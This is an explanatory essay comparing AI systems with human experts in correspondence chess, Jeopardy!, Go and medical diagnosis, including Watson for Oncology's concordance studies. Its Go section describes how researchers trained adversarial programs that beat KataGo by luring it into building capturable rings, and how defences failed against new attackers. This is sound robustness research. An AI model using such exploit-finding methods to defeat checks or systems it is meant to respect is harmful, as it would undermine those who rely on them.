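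The result became a popular argument for human–machine teams in general. As late as 2018, Nastasio called the "centaur", a person working with an engine and a good database, the strongest chess player in the world. Wolff Morrow, the American correspondence champion he interviewed, said that a player who simply copied the engine would earn a decent rating but never reach the top. Morrow also predicted that centaur chess would not last much longer, because players would soon be able to prepare openings that never lost.

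Correspondence chess is the best place to check, because its players have days for each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines. Edwards, who won the 32nd ICCF world championship, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that Hans Berliner won the fifth with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards's own margin was two, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

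The next final had 126 draws and ten wins, according to Tani (2025) in the ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. All ten wins followed the sudden death of one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, so nobody won a game by playing better. The ten players who had drawn all their other games shared the title. Participants in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, also give 126 draws but mistakenly say there were no decisive games. Tani (2026) reported a year later that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of draws at about 98% in many correspondence tournaments.

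Edwards thinks people can still contribute long-term plans that lie beyond an engine's search. In his world final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves until his opponent, Sergey Osipov, advanced a pawn. He believed he could win by forcing the pawn further forward, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules make a draw. He settled for another plan, and the game was drawn anyway. Some participants in the Lichess discussion agree that a person's guidance is essential, especially in the opening.

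Others there reply that people now affect the result only by making mistakes. Their example is a recent qualifying game in which Black overrode the engine, played a move that even a weak engine immediately rates as bad, and lost.

So many draws can't settle the argument, because two excellent teams would get the same results as two people copying their engines' moves. A test for synergy would enter an unaided engine in the same tournament, with the same hardware and time. One participant suggests running Stockfish for three minutes a move and expects it to draw every game, but knows nobody willing to try. A finer scoring scale might also help. Nickel is organising a 78-game tournament to test one that can split a draw 3–1 in favour of the player with more material. For now, whatever the best players add is too small to win a game against another good team, but an impatient person can still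 weaken a team considerably.

### Watson and the buzzer

A chess engine must move on its turn even when its evaluation of the position is uncertain, but a player on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* can choose not to answer. The host reads a clue, and the first player to press a buzzer may answer, winning money if right and losing the same amount if wrong. In February 2011, IBM's computer system Watson beat two of the show's greatest champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, finishing with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600.

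Watson had no internet connection during the match. It analysed the wording of each clue, searched a stored collection of text and made a long list of candidate answers. Many small programs then scored the evidence for each candidate. One might check whether the dates fitted, and another whether the candidate was the right type, such as a city or a person. A formula trained on old clues combined the scores into a single confidence rating for each candidate.

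Watson pressed the buzzer only if the confidence score for its best answer passed a threshold. A player who answers an $800 clue wins or loses $800, so an answer with a 50% chance of being right gains nothing on average, and 50% is a natural starting threshold. IBM varied the threshold with the state of the game because a player who is far behind has more reason to take risks than one who is far ahead.

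The dispute afterwards was about buzzer speed. Players may not buzz until a member of the show's staff switches on a set of lights, and anyone who presses early is locked out for a quarter of a second. Watson received an electronic signal when the lights came on and could press its button within about a hundredth of a second, much faster than a person can react. Jennings pointed out that good players know most of the answers, so buzzer speed often determines who gets to respond. IBM replied that people could anticipate when the host would finish his sentence, which Watson could not, and that Watson still had to finish its calculation before it could buzz.

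Speed on the buzzer is part of *Jeopardy!*, so Watson won fairly. But the dollar totals reflect both knowledge and reaction time, so they don't establish that Watson knew more than Jennings. Testing that would have required all three contestants to answer every clue without a buzzer.

The threshold did not apply in the final round of the first game, where everyone has to answer. The category was US cities, and Watson answered "Toronto", with five question marks to show its low confidence. It had bet only $947. IBM later took Watson into hospitals, where a wrong answer could do much more harm.

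### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

Watson's low confidence gave some warning of its mistake, but the Go program KataGo has lost games in which it gave no such warning until it was too late.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, as Leela did, and is far stronger than the best professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies.

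The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early when KataGo was playing without search. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a second attacker, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 search steps per move. At 10 million steps per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

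The attacker is otherwise a bad Go player. By the formula above, a score of 97.3% would make it about 620 Elo points stronger than KataGo, yet it loses to ordinary club players, whom KataGo would beat easily. Elo ratings can't describe this because they give each player one number, which works only if players can be ranked in a single order of strength.

During most of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before it lost the ring of stones, so a person who intervened only when the estimate fell would have been too late. Someone who understood the trick would have seen it coming, and people can learn it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help. He won even after giving it nine free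 stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of 400 games against the updated KataGo, which was using 4,096 search steps per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own practice on ring positions, which by then had gone on for much longer. The second was nine rounds of training in which defender and attacker took turns to train against each other. The third was a new Go program built on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the older design had caused the weakness. The researchers trained new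 attackers against each defence.

| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The two rows for December 2023 involve different attackers, as do the two for the arms race. Most of the attackers used some variant of the ring. The 91% result came from a new attack in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing and then could not recapture because the rules forbade it.

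The defences reliably stopped attacks that the program had already encountered, and they made new ones harder to find. The attacker that won 81% of games when the defender could search 512 steps won only 4% when it could search 4,096. But no defence held against every new attacker, and some successful attackers needed a small fraction of the computing used for the defence. The strongest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. A later one may well resist every attack in the table, but the results so far give little reason to expect it to resist a new one.

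People play like this only when they are trying to break the program, so the result is most relevant where people gain from fooling a machine, as in fraud detection. Wang and colleagues also allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been an easy game in which to defend a program, since the program is far better than people and an attacker can only make legal moves. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Neither high average strength nor years of apparently successful use guaranteed good play in the worst case.

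### What a contest leaves out

At the 2025 ICPC, the leading university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026).

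These contests are good evidence of ability at the task they set, but they leave out much of a professional's job, such as deciding which facts to collect. Both players in a chess game see the whole board, so there are no "broken-leg cases", in which a person knows a decisive fact that the program lacks. Fixed rules also let a program practise millions of times on an exact copy of the real task, which is impossible in a hospital because there is no exact copy of its patients.

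Every game also ends with a recorded result. But if a doctor sends a patient home and the patient falls ill in another city, the hospital may never find out. A machine trained on that hospital's records, or a researcher who uses them to test the machine, will then count the decision as correct.

Failure in a contest also does little harm. KataGo could lose thousands of games to its attackers without hurting anyone, which is how the researchers found its weakness. A rating counts even the most foolish defeat the same as a narrow one. A fault that appeared in one game in 10,000 would barely change an engine's rating, but an equally rare fault in a group of hospitals that read 200,000 scans a year would affect about 20 patients' scans.

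## Diagnosis compared on recorded cases

A doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, so researchers who compare doctors with machines often use old cases whose final diagnosis is already known. They hide that diagnosis, give the rest of the record to doctors and to a machine, and check each answer against the known diagnosis.

Studies that use recorded cases are cheap, and a machine's wrong diagnosis harms nobody. The doctors and the machine diagnose the same cases, so neither can score better by getting easier ones. Researchers can also keep the doctors' answers and compare each new machine's answers with them.

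### From formulas to language models

Psychologists collected comparisons like this for decades before language models existed. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in which clinicians and a formula or statistical table had predicted the same outcomes in health or behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. In an earlier count, which Grove published with Meehl in 1996, the formula did better in 64 comparisons, the clinicians did better in eight, and the two were roughly equal in 64.

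More experienced clinicians fared no better against the formulas, and clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. This is some evidence against the broken-leg argument, since clinicians would most expect to learn about a broken leg in an interview. But in nearly half the studies, clinicians and formulas did about equally well. The review therefore supports using a formula at least as much because it is cheaper and no worse as because it is better.

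Those formulas needed somebody to choose and code the relevant facts in advance, and they usually predicted one of a few outcomes. A doctor with a baffling patient has to choose among thousands of diseases, using notes written in ordinary prose. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard test of this skill to 1959, when Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed judging diagnostic computers on difficult written cases. The cases have usually come from the clinicopathological conferences published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which a doctor reasons through a puzzling real case before learning the answer.

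Exam questions are easier to mark, but they no longer distinguish between the best machines. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a model called Darwin scored 100% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues ran six experiments with o1, a large language model OpenAI released in 2024. The most realistic used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers stopped each record at three points: triage, when a nurse first decides how urgent the case is; the emergency physician's assessment; and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1 and two attending physicians (fully trained senior doctors) each listed up to five possible diagnoses.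 Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the number of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

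o1 was furthest ahead at triage, when the record contained the least information. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission, where o1 led Physician 1 by only two patients and Physician 1 led Physician 2 by seven. The comparison group was very small, with only two doctors, both specialists in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine. Another pair might have done noticeably better or worse.

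The grading was also imprecise. The two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.51, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Random disagreement should not favour either side as long as the graders can't recognise the machine's lists. One grader answered "can't tell" for 94.4% of them. The other did so for 83.6% and guessed correctly for 15.2%, so nearly all of that grader's guesses seem to have been right. The blinding therefore worked for most lists, but perhaps not for all.

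The other five experiments tested an early version, o1-preview, on written cases, and many of the doctors' scores came from previous studies. On 143 of the journal's conference cases, the model listed the right diagnosis 78.3% of the time. It did better than the doctors on the 101 of those cases that they had attempted. The next table covers three more experiments, the first of which produced two measures.

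| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Doctors | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up the reasoning behind a diagnosis | 20 | Full marks for 78 of 80 answers | Full marks for 28 of 80 (attending physicians) and 16 of 72 (trainees) | Yes |
| Listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss | 18 | Median of 92% listed | Similar | No |
| Choosing the next steps in a patient's care | 5 | Median score 89% | Median score 34% | Yes |
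| Diagnosing cases kept from publication | 6 | Median score 97% | Median score 74% | No |

In the remaining experiment, 553 doctors and other clinicians had estimated the probability of disease before and after a test. The model did about as well as GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more than either model's.

The result on diagnoses that must not be missed matters most for emergency care, where a doctor's first job is to rule out whatever could kill the patient soon. The model's median score was high, but a quarter of its answers included at most about 62% of the dangerous diagnoses. The test was too small to show whether doctors do better or worse than the model.

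The comparison on unpublished cases was also small and used only six. The model scored about 20 percentage points higher than doctors using their usual reference materials, but with so few cases, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 41 points. This is weak evidence that the model does better than the doctors, and even weaker evidence that they do equally well.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) called an earlier version of the paper *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, but they had dropped "superhuman" by the time it appeared in *Science* in April 2026. The new title fits the mixed results better. However, OpenAI has replaced o1 several times since, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well, so their figures may well understate what current machines can do.

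### A machine that orders the tests

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft tested a later OpenAI model, o3, on a harder version of the task, in which it had to gather facts that were already supplied in the experiments described above. They turned 304 consecutive conference cases into a kind of interview. The doctor or machine starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis.

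A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If a doctor or machine orders a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was unhelpful. Physicians checked 508 of its replies, objected to eight and found none that gave away the diagnosis. A third model scores the final answer from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct because the patient's care would be largely the same as with the exact diagnosis.

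The researchers priced each test using a US health system's price list and charged $300 for each visit to a doctor. This prevents a machine from appearing skilled merely because it ordered every available scan.

Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One role keeps a ranked list of diagnoses and another picks tests to distinguish between them. The other three argue against the leading diagnosis, object to poor-value tests and check the output for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel first asked about hand sanitizer, then confirmed it with a targeted test, at a cost of $795.

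| Who or what made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians without outside aids | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, an older model, alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator using o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Orchestrator using o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several orchestrator panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the machine's lead in accuracy came from the language model, o3. With no budget limit, adding the panel raised o3's accuracy by about three points, which was not statistically significant, but cut the cost by 40%. The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, whereas the machines' figures cover all 304. This difference doesn't exaggerate the machines' lead, because the machines tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the whole set.

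A later version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives Microsoft's new figures. The orchestrator diagnosed 83% of the conference cases correctly, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On a new set of more typical emergency cases, the orchestrator scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

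### Are the cases a fair test?

Journals publish cases because they are puzzling, so a score on them is a poor guide to performance in a clinic where most people have a cold or a sore back. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false alarms. A program that always proposed a rare disease would lose little on such a test, but in a clinic it would send many healthy people for scans.

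The emergency cases partly answer this objection, because Brodeur and colleagues chose their patients at random rather than for their difficulty. But all 76 reached the third stage, admission to hospital, so the sample leaves out patients who were sent home, as most emergency patients are. The study therefore didn't test decisions about who can safely go home, which are a large part of an emergency department's work.

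The machines were also given only text. Brodeur and colleagues point out that doctors also use sights and sounds, such as how distressed a patient seems, and that language models have been weaker at reasoning about anything other than text. The doctors in the study read the same text, so the comparison was a fair test of reasoning, but it ruled out broken-leg cases, in which a person knows something decisive that the machine's data leaves out.

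The text o1 read was also partly the doctors' own work, because a nurse or doctor had already questioned and examined the patient and decided what to write down. In KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, makes a similar criticism of ordinary medical tests: "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". His team's system has to ask for its facts, which is an improvement. But the Gatekeeper replies in precise clinical language, while a patient may forget, misunderstand the question or leave out something embarrassing.

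*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which accuracy fell from 82% on written case summaries to 62.7% in conversations with several turns. In its own review of 39 collections of medical test questions, leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam questions but only 45% to 69% on tests meant to resemble practice. Gong and colleagues conclude that letting such models work alone is not currently justifiable. The scores are poor support for that conclusion, because they come from models available by August 2025 and a low score doesn't show that doctors would do better. On Microsoft's conference cases, a score of 45% would have beaten all 21 physicians, the best of whom got 41%.

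The conference cases are in print, so the machines' training text may have included the answers. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing o1-preview's results on cases from before and after its training text ended. The model's lists included the right diagnosis in 87 of 109 earlier cases (79.8%) and 25 of 34 later ones (73.5%), a difference that chance could easily produce. But with only 34 later cases, the check could have missed a moderate benefit from memory.

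Other results are harder to attribute to memory. The hospital's emergency records were not public. Nori and colleagues withheld the 56 newest cases from their developers until the design was final, and most of those cases appeared after the models' training ended. Memory may have added a few points to some scores, but it can't plausibly account for a lead of 40 or 60 points.

### Are the scoring and the doctors a fair test?

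A long list is more likely than a short one to contain the right diagnosis. On the 143 conference cases, o1-preview's list included the correct diagnosis 78.3% of the time, but put it first only 52% of the time. A list is much less useful to a doctor who has to investigate ten possibilities than to one who finds the answer at the top. But long lists can't explain the machine's lead in the emergency experiment, where doctors and machines could each list at most five diagnoses, or in Microsoft's test, where each could give only one.

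A grader who checks only whether the list includes the right answer may also overlook missing diseases that a careful doctor would want to exclude. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes research by Arya Rao and colleagues, who found that current models were very accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities. That fits the uneven results on diagnoses that must not be missed. For emergency care, a hospital should want models scored on the list of possibilities as well as on the final diagnosis.

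Full marks for written reasoning deserve more suspicion because the scale rewards good documentation. A language model can write a complete and orderly explanation in seconds, whereas a busy trainee may reason well but write little. The model's 78 perfect scores out of 80 are impressive, but they are probably a better guide to its note-writing than to its diagnostic ability.

Microsoft used o3 to mark the answers as well as to produce its best ones, which could have favoured the machine. To check for this, Microsoft's own physicians marked 56 of the machine's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors'. They disagreed with the automatic marks on five of the 112, and thought four of those five marks were too strict. This is reassuring, although independent physicians would have been better.

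The physicians' part of Microsoft's first comparison drew the most criticism. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that the 21 physicians could not consult textbooks or colleagues, and that 21 is too few for broad conclusions. Nori and colleagues banned search engines because the answers were online. They also asked the physicians to complete as many cases as they could, and the physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A hospital doctor would usually spend much longer on a patient this puzzling.

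The newer version partly addresses this complaint. Physicians who could use books and the internet scored 36% rather than 22%, which closed 14 points of a 61-point gap. Some might have come across the published cases, which would make 36% too high.

But none of the comparisons includes the specialists who would normally handle such patients. All 21 physicians were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and part of a generalist's job is to recognise when to refer a patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether the machine should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. The 47-point lead over a generalist with references is relevant in a remote clinic with one doctor and no specialist within a day's travel, but much less relevant in a teaching hospital. Nobody has yet shown how the machine compares with a team of specialists working on the same cases.

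### Who gets the wrong diagnosis

A machine can do well on average and still do badly for a particular group of patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes that the emergency study includes no analysis of where or for whom o1 fails. Its mistakes might be concentrated among elderly patients, people who don't speak English, or people with unusual symptoms. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London adds that we can infer little from results in Boston about a 78-year-old with a head injury in London.

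The published results don't show whether o1 is failing a particular group of patients, and 76 patients were too few to show it. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis for 25 of them. Dividing those 25 by age, language and type of illness would leave two or three patients in most groups. To find out, a hospital would need thousands of its own cases, with those characteristics recorded.

The averages also don't show whether o1 and the doctors missed the same patients. At triage, Physician 1 missed the diagnosis for 34 people. If none of them was among the 25 whom o1 missed, at least one of the two lists was right for all 76 patients, and a good way of choosing between the lists could have done much better than either alone. If all 25 were among the 34, Physician 1 could have added nothing to o1's total of 51. The published percentages are consistent with both possibilities. Researchers could settle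 this with almost no extra work by reporting, for each patient, whether the doctor and o1 were right.

### What happens to the patient

Nobody treated a patient based on any of these answers. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, objected to the claim in a press release for the emergency study that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room "decisions". The task was to write a second opinion from the record, whereas the treating doctors also had to examine the patient, choose a treatment and take responsibility for it. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept for much the same reason.

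A better list of diagnoses helps a patient only if it changes the care that follows. Between triage and admission, o1's lead over Physician 1 shrank from nine patients to two as hospital staff added information to the record. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the machine's main benefit would be reaching the same diagnosis sooner. A delay of a few hours can be fatal for someone with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but usually matters much less for someone with gallstones. An early wrong diagnosis could also harm patients by misleading doctors, and old records can't show how often doctors would follow it.

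According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will use the orchestrator directly and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. Real patients' answers would replace the Gatekeeper's tidy ones. The study still wouldn't measure the orchestrator's effect on patients' health unless some doctors used its assessments in treatment and others did not.

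## A case history: IBM Watson in cancer care

Before Microsoft, IBM had a machine that appeared to be far ahead of doctors. In February 2013 the British edition of *Wired* reported that Watson, which had won *Jeopardy!* two years earlier, diagnosed lung cancer correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. It attributed the figures to Samuel Nussbaum, chief medical officer of WellPoint, an American health insurer that was developing medical uses for Watson with IBM. The physician Steven Peskin quoted the headline in a trade magazine: "IBM's Watson is better at diagnosing cancer than human doctors."

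Neither IBM nor WellPoint appears to have published any test that produced those figures. IBM later sold Watson to hospitals as an adviser on cancer treatment. Researchers tested that product, but mostly in a way that couldn't show whether it was better than doctors.

### Where the 90% came from

IBM presented its medical products in New York on 8 February 2013. Dale Lane (2013), who worked on Watson at IBM, collected tweets about the event. According to one, WellPoint's chief medical officer talked about using Watson to raise "evidence based care" from about 50% to more than 90%. This was a hope about how many patients would get treatment supported by research. Another tweet presented the figures as results, with doctors "50% accurate" and Watson 90% "when trained". SiliconANGLE's *Paging Dr. Watson! IBM Puts Its AI to Work in Healthcare* (2013) reported that Watson could help doctors make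 accurate treatment decisions 90% of the time. None of these versions mentions diagnosis.

The 50% probably came from research on American medicine in general, not from testing doctors and Watson on the same lung cancer cases. SiliconANGLE's *Watson in Healthcare Goes Live at Memorial Sloan-Kettering, WellPoint* (2013) quotes Nussbaum telling an IBM conference in June 2013 that, according to studies, patients got the right treatment only 55% of the time, so they might as well "flip a coin". The 90% is unlikely to have come from treating patients, because doctors had used Watson in only a few cases by then.

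The closest thing to a published result from that year is a conference abstract, *Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013), about a lung cancer prototype built by IBM, WellPoint and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The developers trained it on 420 invented cases and 525 anonymized real ones. They reported that it was getting better at identifying treatment options, but described no comparison with doctors. *Assessing the performance of Watson for oncology* (Kris, Gucalp and colleagues, 2015) presented a test on actual clinical cases.

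IBM encouraged the confusion by calling its demonstration a "Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment Adviser". Fitzgerald (2013), in *Watson's medical expertise offered commercially*, wrote that one product would "help diagnose and treat lung cancer", while Insurance Journal (2013) ran almost the same story with the words "help assess treatments". Both reported that Watson had improved its performance by 240% since the quiz show. SiliconANGLE described the 240% as an increase in speed, which doesn't make a recommendation more likely to be right.

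### What hospitals bought

Watson for Oncology ranked treatments for patients whom doctors had already diagnosed with cancer. According to The Hospitalist, Watson analysed more than 100 facts about a patient, then marked treatments green for "recommended", amber for "for consideration" or red for "not recommended". In the best-known study, two trainee cancer specialists read each patient's records and entered the facts by hand. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, suggested that the trainees may have done the harder part of the work.

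IBM's publicity emphasized how much medical text Watson had processed, which reached nearly 15 million pages by the end of 2015. But *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine* points out that its recommendations relied on physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering telling it how to treat patients with particular characteristics, rather than on its own analysis of that text. A couple of dozen physicians did this, and they could enter their own preferences even when the evidence was thin, according to a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, which Scientific American carried as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Training Watson on seven types of cancer took nearly six years. "It's been a struggle to update, I'll be honest," said Mark Kris, who led the training.

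A hospital that used Watson was therefore getting something close to a second opinion from Memorial Sloan Kettering. That could be valuable in a town with no cancer specialist, but it was less useful where local conditions differed from New York's. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in one South Korean study, agreement between doctors and Watson fell from 64% to 20% after the health system began paying for newer biological drugs for advanced bowel cancer. Doctors switched to the new drugs, while Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy.

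### Agreement with the doctors at Manipal

Most studies of Watson for Oncology measured *concordance*, the share of cases in which its recommendations agreed with those of particular experts. The best-known study covered 638 breast cancer cases at Manipal Hospitals in Bangalore, India. The experts were the hospital's tumour board, 12 to 15 specialists who meet weekly to agree on treatments.

Watson's 2016 recommendations agreed with 73% of the board's original decisions, which were up to three years old. Agreement was 79% for the 514 cases in which the cancer had not spread and about 45% for the 124 in which it had. The board then reviewed the cases of disagreement again, without seeing Watson's answers, and overall agreement rose to 90%. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, reported a final figure of 93%. Four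 of the paper's 11 authors were current or retired IBM staff.

The 45% for metastatic cancer, like the 73%, comes from before the board's second look, though IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* presents it as an exception to the 90%. According to *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards*, the published paper gives 86% for stage IV, the metastatic stage. Most of the rise from 45% to 86% probably came from the second look.

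IBM took the increase from 73% to 90% as evidence that Watson had kept up with the science. That may be true of some cases, because new treatments had appeared since the board's first decisions. But Coiera points out that the board reconsidered only its disagreements with Watson, so agreement could rise but not fall. If the board had also reconsidered the 73% of cases where they agreed, and had switched one in ten to a treatment that Watson didn't suggest, agreement would have ended at about 86% instead of 93%.

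The researchers also defined agreement generously, counting a case as a match if the board's choice was anywhere on Watson's green or amber lists. Coiera could not find out how long the amber list was. In the first comparison, the board's choice was on the green list in only 46% of cases.

IBM did not treat doctors' disagreement with Watson as evidence against it. It wrote that "Watson wasn't wrong" in the metastatic cases and that doctors had often overridden good recommendations because of a patient's circumstances. This does happen. IBM's author, a cancer doctor, described a patient who wanted a treatment that would not make her hair fall out before her daughter's wedding. But no result could count against Watson if agreement with doctors is taken as evidence that it is right and disagreement is always attributed to the patient's circumstances.

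Wu and colleagues found 26 studies of Watson for Oncology, in which its agreement with doctors ranged from 23% to 96%. Some of the low figures had little to do with medical judgement. In one Chinese study of metastatic breast cancer, agreement was 27.5%, and about two-fifths of the disagreements arose because Watson recommended a class of drugs that was not yet available in China.

### Why agreement can't establish superiority

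Suppose 100 patients each have two possible treatments, and we know which is better for each patient. Experts choose the better treatment for 80 of them. The table shows three machines that might advise on the same patients.

| Machine | Agreement with experts | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the experts | 100% | 80 |
| Disagrees only on the 20 patients the experts got wrong | 80% | 100 |
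| Disagrees on 20 patients the experts got right | 80% | 60 |

A machine that always agrees with the experts can never outperform them. The other two machines have the same concordance, although one is perfect and the other is much worse than the experts. To tell these two apart, we would need to know who was right when each machine disagreed with the experts.

When a machine and the experts choose the same treatment, they are either both right or both wrong, so their accuracy can't differ by more than the share of cases on which they disagree. If Watson and the Manipal board had chosen the same treatment 93% of the time, Watson could have been at most seven percentage points more or less accurate than the board. High concordance could therefore support a claim that a machine is about as good as a tumour board, but not that it is 40 points better. The Manipal figure doesn't fully support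 even the weaker claim, because it includes treatments on the amber list, which were not Watson's first choice.

Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors* reported a similar point about IBM's own expectations, that Watson would not add much value if it always agreed with the doctors.

### A blinded comparison at Bumrungrad

Researchers at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, working with IBM, tried to find out whether Watson or the doctors were right. An earlier study there had found 83% concordance between the two, according to pharmaphorum's *Studies show IBM Watson reaches mostly same cancer decisions as doctors*. In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) went beyond measuring agreement.

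The researchers took patients the hospital had treated in 2017 and 2018, before their doctors could see Watson's advice, and paired each treatment with an option from Watson's green list. The two treatments were identical in 166 of the 313 pairs, and the researchers counted these as acceptable without further review. Four experienced oncologists from the hospital judged the rest without knowing which treatment came from Watson. They considered a treatment acceptable if it complied with the hospital's practice.

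| Cancer | Pairs | Watson's option unacceptable | Doctors' treatment unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 126 | 36 | 33 |
| Colon | 70 | 11 | 3 |
| Lung | 88 | 24 | 9 |
| Rectal | 29 | 4 | 2 |
| All | 313 | 75 (24%) | 47 (15%) |

For lung cancer, the subject of the original claim, the panel found about 90% of the doctors' treatments acceptable, compared with 73% of Watson's. In 66 pairs of treatments the panel accepted only one, choosing the doctors' 47 times and Watson's 19 times. In another 32 pairs it accepted both but preferred one, choosing Watson's 18 times and the doctors' 14 times. Suwanvecho and colleagues conclude that the panel favoured each side about equally often, but this is true only of the pairs in which it accepted both treatments.

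The test favoured each side in some ways. The judges worked at the hospital and judged treatments by its own practice, which favoured its doctors. But the researchers included only cases in which Watson's options were available in Thailand, which ruled out some of the failures seen in China. IBM funded the study, and any resulting bias would presumably have helped Watson. A panel from elsewhere might have found a smaller gap, but these results don't support the idea that Watson was better than the doctors.

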